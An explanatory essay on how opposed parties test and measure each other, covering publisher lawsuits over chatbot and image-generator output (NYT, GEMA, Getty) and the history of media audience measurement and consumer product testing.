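Suppose the publisher ran the test and the company can't see the answers. The publisher shows readers 60 flawed answers, which could be out of 200 or 20,000. If the publisher announced beforehand that it would ask 200 questions, a careful reader can still infer that the other 140 answers were sound, because the publisher would otherwise have shown them. Announcing the number of questions in advance can therefore give readers much of the information an opponent would have revealed.

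The reverse happens when the answers come from usage logs that only the company can search. Suppose the publisher has found only 15 of the flawed answers, while the company still shows its 140. A trusting reader would put the rate at 15 ÷ 155 ≈ 10%, a third of the true figure. The reader would need to know the total to notice that 45 answers were missing.

The example also assumed that everyone agrees on what counts as a flaw. Suppose instead that 40 answers are plainly flawed, 120 are plainly sound and 40 are borderline. The publisher presents 80 answers as flawed, and the company presents 160 as sound. The reader learns that the rate lies between 20% and 40%, and further argument between the two parties won't narrow that range. Their disagreement is still useful because it identifies the 40 answers that a third party needs to judge. The range could be much wider in practice. In the EBU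 study, 17% of answers had significant problems with general accuracy and another 31% had "some issues", so a publisher that counted every issue as serious could have claimed 48%.

Opposition can also end, for example when a publisher signs a licensing deal. The publisher then has less reason to show the 60 flawed answers, while the company has as much reason as before to show the 140.

Outside the courts, opponents have occasionally corrected each other. Thomson Reuters complained about the Stanford study of legal research tools, and a test of the right product followed. But the company could have kept refusing access. A judge can order both sides to hand over records, so a lawsuit comes closer to the conditions of the example.

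### The New York Times v. OpenAI

When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages of its articles almost word for word. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and accused the newspaper of paying someone to "hack" its products. OpenAI did not dispute that its model had produced the passages, but it argued that they were not typical because the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts, with prompts that ordinary people would not use.

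Commentators could not settle that dispute from the outside. Techdirt's *OpenAI’s Motion To Dismiss Highlights Just How Weak NYT’s Copyright Case* (2024) took OpenAI's side, shortly after a law professor and a journalist explained in *Ars Technica* why the newspaper might win. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims to continue, partly because of the many examples. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the examples were typical.

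The publishers needed ChatGPT's conversation logs to find out how often ordinary users receive copied articles. OpenAI resisted on privacy grounds and proposed to search a sample of the logs itself, handing over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. The publishers would then have depended on OpenAI's choice of search terms. The court ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed.

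PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that, in a brief filed in October 2026, OpenAI said its expert had found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction there, or 1.2 per million conversations. If the conversations are independent, sampling error alone would allow a true rate of roughly 0.8 to 1.8 per million. OpenAI says the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates. If so, forcing both sides to work from the same data has nearly settled a question they had argued about for almost three years.

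The figure is still narrow. It excludes close paraphrases and false attributions, and its denominator includes every conversation, even those about recipes or computer code. If 1% of the conversations were about news, the rate among those would be about one in 8,000. An overall rate of 1.2 per million would also mean 1,200 reproductions in every billion conversations.

The publishers quote their opponents' experts too, and they say those experts admit that the models did not need news articles to generalise (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). A concession from the other side's expert is usually more persuasive than a claim from one's own. But each side chose which concessions to quote, and the full briefs are under seal, so outsiders can't check the context.

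The publishers also say they never had proper access to the evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they asked the judge to sanction OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs. They also accuse OpenAI of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their work. If the allegations are true, the publishers were in the same position as the one who found only 15 of the 60 flawed answers.

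In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Stein to decide the main questions without a trial, and by early December he had not ruled. The case has grown, and publishers now assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The publishers' motion covers only training, so whether OpenAI could lawfully copy the articles to train its models may matter more than how often ChatGPT's answers copy them.

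On 6 November the judge also accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, many of whom had interests of their own. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists publishers' associations on one side and technology associations on the other. The Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency say in their joint brief that they advocate no outcome, but Hendrix notes that their argument favours the publishers. A decision-maker who has to allow for each party's interests needs to recognise when a brief presented as neutral favours one side.

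### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. GEMA had used simple prompts to ask ChatGPT for the lyrics, and ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of them. OpenAI argued that its models store no copies of particular texts and only reflect what they learned from their training data as a whole. It also argued that users are responsible for the answers their prompts produce.

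In November 2025 the Munich court ruled largely for GEMA. It found that the models had memorised the lyrics, which were too long and matched too closely for coincidence. It held OpenAI responsible for the answers because simple requests had been enough to produce them. The objection OpenAI had raised against the *New York Times* was therefore much weaker here.

The nine songs were good evidence that the models contained those lyrics, which was all GEMA needed to prove. They are poor evidence about songs in general because GEMA chose famous ones, and models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data.

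OpenAI's appeal was still open at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026) on the German music site laut.de. By then the same court had also ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, a company whose AI generates music, in a case over six songs. That ruling was not final either. Suno denied copying songs directly but admitted during the case that it had used "Forever Young", among others, while developing its product. GEMA could not have been certain of this from testing the product from outside.

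### Getty Images v. Stability AI

The most thorough examination of an owner's tests took place in London. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, accused Stability AI of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's pictures. Some of Stable Diffusion's images carried a distorted version of the watermark that Getty puts on unlicensed copies.

The High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) compares tests by both sides. By the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It had also dropped its claim about copied pictures in the output because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. For its trade mark claim, Getty had to show that each version of the model had probably given at least one user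 in the United Kingdom a watermarked image.

| Test | Source of the prompts | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getty's watermark experiments | Captions from Getty's website, rewordings of them, and prompts written for the case | Watermarks from all five older versions, but none from the two newest in 2,600 attempts | Probably overstates the rate |
| Stability's first experiment | 1,000 random prompts from a public collection | No watermarks in 4,000 images from each of four versions | Probably understates the rate |
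| Stability's second experiment | 525 Getty captions that users of Getty's own AI tool had entered | One possible case in about 2,100 images from each of four versions | Too few prompts |
| Sample under an agreed protocol | 10,000 prompts by users of the two newest versions | One prompt shared at least five words with a Getty caption | Covers prompts, not watermarks |

Stability called Getty's experiments "wilful contrivance", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). But Stability's own expert, Thomas Brox, accepted that they were valid as "a proof of existence", meaning they showed that some prompts produce watermarks. Getty's expert, Hany Farid, agreed that they could not show how likely watermarks were. The woman who wrote many of the prompts said she had only been trying to get watermarks and had not cared whether the pictures were any good.

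The judge disregarded the prompts that Getty had copied or adapted from its captions, because Getty had no evidence that real users of Stable Diffusion wrote such prompts. But she accepted some shorter prompts that contained stock phrases, since people outside the case had used those phrases and received images with watermarks.

Stability's first experiment had the opposite fault. It found no watermarks from version 2.1, although users had posted watermarked images from that version online. If none of 1,000 random prompts produces a watermark, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. By one estimate given to the court, people made two million images a day through Stability's official channels, so a rate of 0.3% would mean 6,000 watermarked images a day.

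The agreed sample changed the argument the most. Getty had found that 690 of 470,000 prompts in its own AI tool, about 15 in every 10,000, matched its captions by five words or more. Getty inferred that Stable Diffusion users also paste in captions. The sample of 10,000 Stable Diffusion prompts contained only one match, "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anyone might write. If the two groups of users behaved alike, fewer than one in 100,000 such samples would contain so few matches. Getty's witness accepted under cross-examination that users of the two products behave differently.

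Getty then argued that 10,000 prompts were too few. The judge rejected this argument because Getty had agreed to the protocol, chosen the dates, and earlier proposed a sample of the same size. Getty's complaint had some statistical merit, since a sample of 10,000 would miss something that happens once in 50,000 prompts about 82% of the time. Getty had to prove its case, so the gap in the evidence counted against it, but failing to prove a claim doesn't show that the claim was false.

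The lawsuit also revealed internal messages in which Stability's staff discussed how to remove watermarked pictures from the training data before releasing one of the newer versions. These messages helped explain why Getty's experiments had found so few watermarks in those versions, and they supported Stability's defence.

In November 2025 the judge found that the older versions of Stable Diffusion had probably given at least one British user a watermarked image, but that Getty had not shown this for the two newest. Mishcon de Reya notes that she called the resulting infringement "historic" and "extremely limited". She also rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim, because the model does not store the pictures it learned from. That seems to conflict with the Munich ruling, but Getty had not argued that the model contained copies, so the judge never heard the two sides dispute the point.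 Getty took the copyright claim to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, and the court does not seem to have ruled yet.

### Showing that it can happen and showing how often

An owner and a developer can get opposite results without either of them cheating. Suppose that an assistant copies an article once in every 10,000 attempts. A publisher that tries 50,000 times can expect about five examples. A company that checks 1,000 random conversations has a

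(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

chance of finding none. The publisher would then have proved that the system can copy an article, and the company would have shown only that it doesn't happen very often.

The evidence needed depends on the claim. One clear example can prove that a model memorised a song, or that an assistant invented a quote and a correction is due. One false notification about Luigi Mangione gave the BBC good grounds to complain to Apple. But a publisher that says chatbots are taking its readers needs to know how often the chatbots copy its work for people who would otherwise have visited its site.

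A company can also respond to an example without much changing how often the problem occurs. Stability blocked the prompts in Getty's copyright claim, which ended that part of the case but did not show that other prompts were safe. The cleaner training data in newer versions probably did more, because it reduced watermarks whatever the user typed. To find out which kind of repair a company has made, a tester needs prompts the company hasn't seen.

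Getty could have measured the watermark rate far better than either side did. Stability held more than 243 million images that its users had made, and it told Getty that moving them all would take 472 hours and storing them would be very expensive. Getty did not pursue them, though the judge pointed out that it could at least have taken a sample. At the same speed, a random million images would have taken about two hours to move. If one image in 100,000 carried a watermark, that sample would have contained about ten. Software could have done the first round of checking, since Stability had already used a watermark filter on its training data.

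Generated output is also hard for both sides to reproduce. Mishcon de Reya observes that each attempt gives a different result, so an opponent can't repeat a test the way a lawyer can buy a second counterfeit handbag. Repeating a prompt many times can show how often a result occurs, but it may never reproduce the original answer. Testers need to save every answer when they get it, including the ones that don't help their case.

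### Agreeing on the test beforehand

The London sample resembles what psychologists call an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together and say in advance what each result would mean. But each side in a legal dispute still wants to win, while researchers who collaborate this way usually want to find out why their results differ. The researchers also often appoint a neutral person to settle disagreements over the design.

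Gary Latham and Miriam Erez provide an early, successful example. Erez had found that people perform much worse when a manager sets their goals than when they help to set them, while Latham had found little difference. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they designed joint experiments and reported them in *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists* (1988). Much of the disagreement came from the instructions. Latham's experimenters had given people a reason for the goal, whereas Erez's had only stated it. Neither researcher had recorded a false result, and without the joint experiments each might have gone on replicating their own finding for years.

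Kahneman and Deaton reported in 2010 that people's day-to-day happiness stops rising once their income reaches about $75,000, but Killingsworth later found no such limit. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers re-examined the data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) and found that happiness levelled off only for the least happy fifth of people. The earlier survey had measured unhappiness better than happiness, so it could hardly detect improvement among people who were already happy. Broadcasters and AI companies may have a similar problem when one side measures sourcing and the other measures factual accuracy.

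Parties who agree on a test may still disagree about its result. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a large test of two theories of consciousness, whose supporters had agreed on the predictions beforehand. The results contradicted important parts of both theories, but the leading supporters of each kept their theory and disputed what the failures meant. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes a similar outcome among people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither estimate had moved much, although both groups better understood why they disagreed.

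Parties with opposed interests have been better at finding the cause of a disagreement than at changing each other's minds. That may be enough for publishers and AI companies, because the people who most need to learn from their tests are regulators, judges and readers. If both sides have approved the questions and the definition of a serious fault, the loser can't easily reject them afterwards, as Getty discovered. Broadcasters and advertisers have gone further and set up permanent, jointly owned measurement bodies.

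However, an AI company has little reason to join a joint test if it expects to do badly. Getty and Stability already had a court date, and a judge had to approve their protocol. No publisher and AI company seem to have agreed on a comparable test of news answers. Even if they did, they would probably choose a test both could tolerate, which might leave out faults that neither wants to measure, such as answers that repeat mistakes in the publisher's own articles.

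## What does the history of media measurement and monitoring show?

In the early twentieth century, an American newspaper that sold 30,000 copies a day could tell advertisers it sold 50,000, and they had little chance of finding out. Circulation determined the price of advertising, so honest publishers lost money to dishonest ones. In 1914 advertisers, their agencies and publishers jointly founded the Audit Bureau of Circulations, which sent auditors to inspect publishers' records.

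Groups with a political or social cause have also measured the media, usually without asking the people they measured. These groups are more like the broadcasters who tested AI assistants, because both choose the questions, do the marking and want something to change.

### Measurement that both sides own

Publishers want a high circulation figure and advertisers want a low one, but they need to agree on a figure before they can agree on a price. Publishers paid most of the Audit Bureau of Circulations' costs, but advertisers and agencies held most of the seats on its board, so a newspaper that wanted a lenient audit had to get it from a body its customers controlled. Polluting factories in Gujarat also paid for their own audits, but they could choose a lenient auditor.

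This arrangement didn't prevent fraud. In 2004 *Newsday* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* admitted inflating their circulation by tens of thousands of copies a day, which the bureau's audits had missed. Joint ownership can make the rules fair, but auditors still depend on records that somebody may have falsified.

British television had competing audience figures until 1981. The BBC asked people what they had watched the day before, while its commercial rival ITV used meters attached to television sets. Each method tended to favour the broadcaster that used it. After a government committee recommended a single system, the two sides set up Barb. Barb is a joint industry committee, a measurement body that parties with opposed interests own and govern together. Its owners include the BBC, ITV, Sky and a trade body for advertising agencies. It hires research companies to run meters in several thousand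 homes, and it can replace those companies when their contracts end.

Barb doesn't always need permission from the companies it measures. In 2021 it began estimating how much people watched Netflix, using meters in its panel homes. Netflix didn't join Barb until a year later.

In the United States, congressional hearings in 1963 exposed ratings companies that had misdescribed their methods and claimed more precision than their samples could support. Broadcasters responded by founding what is now the Media Rating Council, partly to avoid regulation. The council sets standards and accredits the companies that measure audiences, but it doesn't measure audiences itself, and those companies can't become members.

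| Body | Who governs it | Who pays | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Bureau of Circulations | Advertisers, agencies and publishers | Mostly publishers | The bureau's own auditors |
| Barb | Broadcasters and a trade body for agencies | Broadcasters, agencies and other subscribers | Research contractors, under Barb's supervision |
| Media Rating Council | Broadcasters, advertisers, agencies and online platforms | Members, while each ratings company pays for its own audit | Outside accounting firms |

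### When the council suspended Nielsen

Television networks and advertisers in the United States have long used Nielsen's ratings to set advertising prices. During the pandemic, Nielsen stopped sending staff into its panel homes, so faulty equipment went unrepaired. In early 2021, a trade body for television networks complained that Nielsen was undercounting viewers.

The networks had an obvious interest in a higher count, but they were right. In May 2021 the council reported that Nielsen had understated television use among adults under 50 by roughly 2% to 6% that February. If a network sells $1 billion of advertising priced by the viewer, an undercount of 4% costs it

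$1 billion × (1 ÷ 0.96 − 1) ≈ $42 million.

The council suspended the accreditation of Nielsen's national ratings in September 2021. This did little immediate commercial damage because networks and advertisers had no other figure that everyone accepted, so they kept using the ratings. Nielsen still spent 19 months getting its accreditation back, and the council restored it in April 2023.

An interested party found this error because it was costing that party money. If Nielsen had overcounted by the same amount, advertisers would have paid too much, and they also had votes on the council. The EBU study had no party with an opposing interest involved in the marking, because the AI companies took no part in it.

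### Volunteers who count women in the news

The Global Media Monitoring Project openly promotes equality between women and men in the news. Every five years, volunteers around the world record who appears in the news on a single day. The World Association for Christian Communication coordinates the volunteers, who come mostly from women's groups, universities and journalists' associations.

Volunteers use a common codebook to record details about each person in a story, including their sex, occupation and role, such as expert or eyewitness. Before the monitoring day, teams practise on the same stories and compare their answers. In 2020 they coded about 30,000 stories in 116 countries. Women made up 17% of the people in the news in 1995, 25% in 2020 and 26% in 2025.

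Suppose that volunteers get a person's sex wrong 2% of the time. A true share of 25% would then appear as

0.25 × 0.98 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 26%.

An error of that size can't explain why men outnumber women three to one. But volunteers also judge whether a story challenges stereotypes, which few stories do. If 3% of stories do so and volunteers make mistakes at the same 2% rate, the published figure would be nearly 5%, more than 50% too high. Practice sessions within each country also can't show whether a team in Kenya would judge a story the same way as a team in Sweden.

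A single day can also be unusual. The 2020 monitoring day fell on the day of the first debate between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, which must have put two men into a great many stories. Software can help by covering more days. One program, developed at Simon Fraser University in Canada with a group that campaigns for women's voices, analysed many months of news and found that Canadian outlets quoted men about three times as often as women. The campaigners shared the project's cause, but software that sorts names by sex won't make the mistakes a volunteer would.

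An editor who thinks the news should reflect who holds power can accept the 25% figure and still reject the project's conclusion that editors should change their choices. Because the count doesn't depend on the argument, the project is useful to people who disagree with its conclusion.

### Two watchdogs from opposite sides

The Media Research Center, a conservative group founded in 1987, looks for liberal bias in the American media. Media Matters for America, a progressive group founded in 2004, looks for conservative misinformation. Each has a reason to study subjects that make its opponents look bad.

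In 2017 the Media Research Center examined how the evening news on ABC, CBS and NBC covered Donald Trump's first 100 days as president. It counted 1,501 negative statements and 186 positive ones, so 89% were negative. The count left out neutral statements and those by partisan sources. If half of all statements had been neutral, only about 45% of the total would have been negative, so readers need to know what the percentage excludes.

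A Harvard study of the same period, by Thomas Patterson, also excluded neutral reports and found that 91% of CBS's coverage and 93% of NBC's was negative. Harvard did not share the Media Research Center's cause, so the similar results make it unlikely that biased marking by the group had produced the pattern. They don't establish that the coverage was unfair, since a president can deserve bad coverage.

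Media Matters has produced figures that are easier to check, such as the time television networks give to climate change. It counted 142 minutes on the main networks' evening and Sunday news programmes in 2018 and 238 minutes in 2019. Someone who thinks 142 minutes was too many can use the same figures, and anyone with the recordings can time the segments again.

Media Matters published its most consequential report in November 2023. It showed screenshots of advertisements for large companies, including IBM and Apple, beside pro-Nazi posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. Several advertisers withdrew. X replied that Media Matters had followed only extremist accounts and big brands, then refreshed the page until the advertisements appeared. According to X, nobody but Media Matters had seen IBM's advertisement next to those posts.

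X did not say that the screenshots were forged. Like Getty's watermark experiments, the screenshots showed that a failure was possible but not how common it was. An advertiser might reasonably consider one failure enough, but Media Matters would have made its report stronger by publishing how many pages it loaded.

### Lawsuits against monitors

X sued Media Matters in Texas that same month. Fortune (2024) reported that Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the case in August 2024 because Media Matters had targeted companies based in Texas, among others. Law360's *X Corp. v Media Matters for America et al* notes that a judge overseeing the case had bought and sold shares in Tesla, Musk's car company, in the year X sued.

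Since then, the two sides have fought largely over where the case should be heard and what each must hand over. In July 2025 an appeals court told the Texas court to reconsider whether to move the case to California, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters' Texas to California Bid* (2025). The case was still in Texas in April 2026, when a judge ordered Media Matters to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process (Brewer, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, 2026). No court seems to have decided yet whether the report was unlawful.

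X had already sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British-based group that had studied hate speech on the platform. X said the research had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), he found that X really wanted to punish the group for its work.

X has appealed, arguing that the group breached its terms by scraping data (using software to copy pages automatically). This argument matters to anyone who tests an online product. MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers* reports that X also calls the group an activist organisation that manipulated data to harm its business, and denies that the group was gathering news. Civil liberties groups reply that scraping is one of the most important tools for independent research on social media, according to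 the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*.

The appeal judges heard the case on 30 September 2026 and had not ruled by early December. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that they sounded sceptical of X, and that one doubted the law could punish anyone for publishing true information. The US government has also tried to expel the group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, from the country. The Free Speech Center's *Imran Ahmed and the Center for Countering Digital Hate* reports that a judge temporarily blocked his detention in December 2025.

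### The Federal Trade Commission's investigations

In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition and consumer regulator, demanded documents from Media Matters and NewsGuard while investigating whether advertisers and their agencies had colluded to boycott certain media. According to an order by the D.C. Circuit (2025), the demand to Media Matters covered every study the group had carried out or commissioned on social media or digital advertising platforms, with the data and code needed to repeat them.

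Researchers often publish such material voluntarily, and a regulator could have good reasons to check a study. But the demand also covered Media Matters' budgets and its communications with other people and groups. In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand, finding that the FTC had probably retaliated against the group for its speech (Chen and Moore, 2025, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*). Media Matters had earlier won similar orders against demands from the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

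Notice & Comment reports that an appeals court voted two to one against letting the FTC's demand go ahead in the meantime. The FTC settled in May 2026. Media Matters (2026) calls the outcome a total victory and says the FTC withdrew the demand and promised never to issue a similar one.

NewsGuard, whose customers include advertisers, has had less success. In September 2025 the FTC attached a condition to a merger between two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic. NewsGuard sued the FTC the following February, and its complaint calls the condition a blacklist (NewsGuard, 2026).

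Then in April 2026 the FTC (2026) announced action against what it called collusion between the largest advertising agencies. Dentsu, WPP and Publicis accepted terms similar to Omnicom's. MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* explains that the agencies can't consider a media company's political views when they buy advertising, unless a client tells them to. The FTC said these terms had settled its concerns about NewsGuard, and it dropped the demand for documents.

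The withdrawal didn't solve NewsGuard's main problem, because the company still expected to lose customers. Its lawyer told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker that a judge refused to suspend the restrictions, saying NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and at a hearing in October 2026 the appeal judges asked its lawyer what harm the FTC had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The judges don't seem to have ruled yet.

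The FTC's theory also threatens some joint bodies. The World Federation of Advertisers ran an alliance that set common standards for where brands should advertise. In 2024, X sued over an alleged boycott, and within days the federation announced that it would close the alliance. Engadget's *Judge tosses out X's advertiser boycott lawsuit* reports that a judge found no antitrust injury. Even so, the federation promised in a July 2026 settlement not to revive the alliance or start a similar one, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026).

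The alliance's standards guided decisions about where to spend money, whereas Barb only counts viewers. A group of publishers that jointly measured chatbot errors would be closer to Barb. If its members then agreed to refuse licences to the companies with the worst scores, it would look more like the alliance and what the FTC objects to.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Both traditions suggest that a tester with a stake in the results should count things that an opponent can recount, such as altered quotes and dead links. The lawsuits are a practical reason for care, since X sued one monitor over how it collected its data and the other over how it produced its examples. A newsroom that sends thousands of automated questions to a chatbot could face either complaint.

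It is much less clear whether AI companies and publishers will ever set up a shared measurement body like Barb. Television networks and advertisers argue about viewer numbers because advertising prices depend on them, and neither side can do business without an agreed figure. No price depends on how often ChatGPT misquotes the BBC. People use ChatGPT without knowing its error rate, and OpenAI can sell subscriptions whether or not broadcasters accept its figures. A publisher that is suing an AI company may even prefer its own evidence to a shared error rate that could turn out to be low.

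Joint measurement lasts only as long as both sides want it. In 2020 Britain's Audit Bureau of Circulations let newspapers keep their sales figures private, and several national papers, including the *Sun*, did so. Print sales had been falling for years, and audited figures were worth less to publishers when they mostly drew attention to the decline.

Licensing could change the incentives. If an AI company paid a newspaper each time an answer used one of its articles, the two would need to agree on the number of such answers, much as advertisers and publishers needed to agree on circulation in 1914. But an answer that misquoted the article might count the same as one that got it right. Viewers have no seat at Barb, and readers would probably have none here either, although they are the people misled by wrong answers.

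## What does the history of consumer and insurer testing show?

Consumer organizations have tested cars and washing machines on buyers' behalf for decades, but readers of chatbot answers have no measurement body of their own. Consumers Union began publishing the American magazine *Consumer Reports* in 1936. Which? followed in Britain in 1957, and the German parliament set up Stiftung Warentest, a product-testing foundation, in 1964.

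All three openly take the buyer's side, but that doesn't make them hostile to manufacturers, because buyers need to know which products are good as well as which are bad. If a tester wrongly condemns a good car, some of its readers will buy a worse one. By contrast, a broadcaster that marked ChatGPT unfairly would lose few viewers, because hardly anyone chooses a broadcaster for its chatbot ratings.

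### How consumer bodies work and where their money comes from

The three bodies buy products in ordinary shops, so manufacturers can't send them specially prepared samples. They also refuse advertising from the companies they test.

Warentest has the most elaborate procedure. Its staff discuss each test plan with an advisory board that includes industry experts. They then buy the samples anonymously and send them to outside laboratories, according to Stiftung Warentest's description of its work. Before publication, each manufacturer receives the main measurements for its own product, without the grades, and can point out mistakes.

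Manufacturers take these opportunities seriously. The German industry federation BDI has published advice for its experts on the boards in *Wie berufene Industrieexperten zur Optimierung der Beratung in Fachbeiräten der Stiftung Warentest*. It encourages them to keep sending data and arguments after a board has met and to make sure their companies check the advance results closely. This could favour large manufacturers that can spare an expert, but Warentest decides the final test plan and the grades.

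A single test costs up to €50,000, according to Monocle. In 2015 Warentest earned €41 million, mostly from its publications, and received €5 million from the federal government, partly as compensation for refusing advertising. The government paid its last grant in 2023, when the foundation's endowment was complete (Stiftung Warentest's *Jahresbericht 2023*), so the government can no longer punish the foundation for an unwelcome report by cutting the next year's grant.

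Each body still has income that could influence its verdicts:

| Body | Main income | Remaining conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Reports | Subscriptions, donations, commissions on sales through its links, fees for its "CR Recommended" mark | Earns more when readers buy something it recommends |
| Stiftung Warentest | Magazines, books, online articles, its endowment, licence fees for its test logo | Can sell more licences if more products get good grades |
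| Which? | Subscriptions, fees for its "Best Buy" logo and its list of approved traders, commissions | Both of these, and it sells advice that chatbots give away |

Fees for a logo are less dangerous than the fees that Gujarat's factories paid their auditors, because a manufacturer can't choose its tester and pays only after a good result. But logo fees still reward leniency. Suppose a tester grades 20 washing machines and charges €10,000 for each logo. If it raises its standard so that four machines pass instead of eight, it could lose up to €40,000, which is most of the cost of an expensive test.

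Income from readers can have the opposite effect, because alarming results attract attention. Both disputes below began with a harsh verdict on a popular product.

### Ritter Sport against Stiftung Warentest

In November 2013 Warentest published a test of 26 nut chocolates. Alabama Public Radio (2013) reported that Warentest graded Ritter Sport's bestselling hazelnut bar "deficient", even though the testers liked the taste. Warentest objected to the label, which listed natural flavouring. It had found piperonal, which smells like vanilla, in the bar and believed it was synthetic. Under European rules, a company can call a flavouring natural only if all its flavouring components come from natural sources.

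Detecting piperonal did not show where it came from. Warentest argued that nobody could produce it naturally, so the label had to be false. *German appeal court rejects ‘natural’ vanilla suit against Ritter* (Nieburg, 2014) reports that Ritter Sport's head of legal objected that a natural method could exist without Warentest knowing of it. The supplier, Symrise, told the court that its piperonal came from the sassafras tree, but according to Just Food, it bought the substance from a third party that it did not name.

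A Munich court barred Warentest from repeating the claim on 28 November 2013, within days of publication, and confirmed the ban in January. Warentest had to withdraw the issue of its magazine, and it lost its appeal in September 2014. According to Gleiss Lutz, which represented Ritter Sport in the case, the first court acknowledged that testers have broad discretion in their assessments but found that the facts did not support this one.

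The two sides disagreed about what the courts had settled. Symrise said the first court had accepted its evidence that the flavouring was natural, while Warentest's chief executive said the question was still open. Both were partly right, because a judge grants a temporary injunction on provisional evidence, without a full trial. The rulings show that Warentest could not support its accusation, but they don't prove that the accusation was false.

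Warentest treated a gap in its own knowledge as evidence against Ritter Sport. Its report would have been much easier to defend if Warentest had said only that the bar contained piperonal, that it knew of no natural way to make the compound commercially, and that the manufacturer had not disclosed its source. A newsroom could make the same mistake if it accuses a chatbot of inventing a quote because reporters there can't find the source, when the quote came from a radio interview that they never checked.

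The overreach also damaged Warentest itself, since the negative headlines made people trust its label less.

### Suzuki against Consumer Reports

*Consumer Reports* fought a much longer battle over the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle that it tested in 1988. Its staff already had reasons to worry about the car. One of them had rolled it at 15 miles an hour on a snowy gravel road, and a safety group had asked the regulator to investigate the model. The appeal court's opinion, 9th Circuit's *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc* (2002), describes the tests that followed:

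1. Two regular test drivers took the Samurai through the magazine's standard course, a sudden double lane change, 37 times without tipping it. Both rated it at least as highly as the other vehicles that day.
2. The organisation's technical director, David Pittle, who was not a test driver, then tried the course. On his tenth run the Samurai tipped onto two wheels, and an onlooker cheered.
3. The head of car testing redesigned the course to reproduce what had happened to Pittle. He shortened the first lane change and moved the obstacle three feet to the left.
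4. Two drivers tested the Samurai on the new course on two days. It tipped every time one of them took a turn at the wheel, on the 15th, second, fifth and second runs. None of the four other models tested there tipped.

The magazine rated the Samurai "Not Acceptable", and sales collapsed. A former employee later testified that, after the early clean runs, the editor in charge of the article had said, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will."

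Changing a test after a surprise can be good practice, because an accident may reveal a danger that the standard test misses. But the testers drove the Samurai until it tipped, and at least one rival had far fewer chances to fail. Counting each driver's runs up to the tip, the Samurai tipped four times in 24 runs, or once in six. The Isuzu Trooper made only four runs on the new course. A vehicle exactly as unstable as the Samurai would get through four runs without tipping

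(5/6)⁴ ≈ 48%

of the time. The Trooper's result is therefore weak evidence that it was more stable. The other three models stayed upright too, so chance is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern. The magazine would still have had a much stronger case if it had fixed the course and the number of runs in advance and then tested every vehicle again.

The American road safety regulator criticised the tests in September 1988 because the results depended on the driver's skill. It also said the Samurai had six fatal rollovers per 100,000 vehicles on the road, while a rival, the Ford Bronco II, had 19. *Consumer Reports* replied that the Samurai had rolled over in 64% of its single-vehicle accidents, compared with 8% for full-sized sedans. Both could be correct, because the regulator measured fatal rollovers among all vehicles on the road and the magazine measured rollovers only among vehicles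 that had crashed. The regulator later adopted a rollover test in which a machine turns the steering wheel, which removes the driver's influence.

Suzuki sued in 1996, after the magazine's anniversary issue repeated that the Samurai "easily rolls over in turns". To win, Suzuki had to prove that Consumers Union knew its statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the appeal court revived it by two votes to one, holding that a jury could reasonably conclude the testers had aimed for a particular result. The court also considered Consumers Union's finances relevant, because the organization had borrowed heavily for a new headquarters and used the Samurai story in its fundraising. Consumers Union replied that announcing the result early had reduced sales of the magazine.

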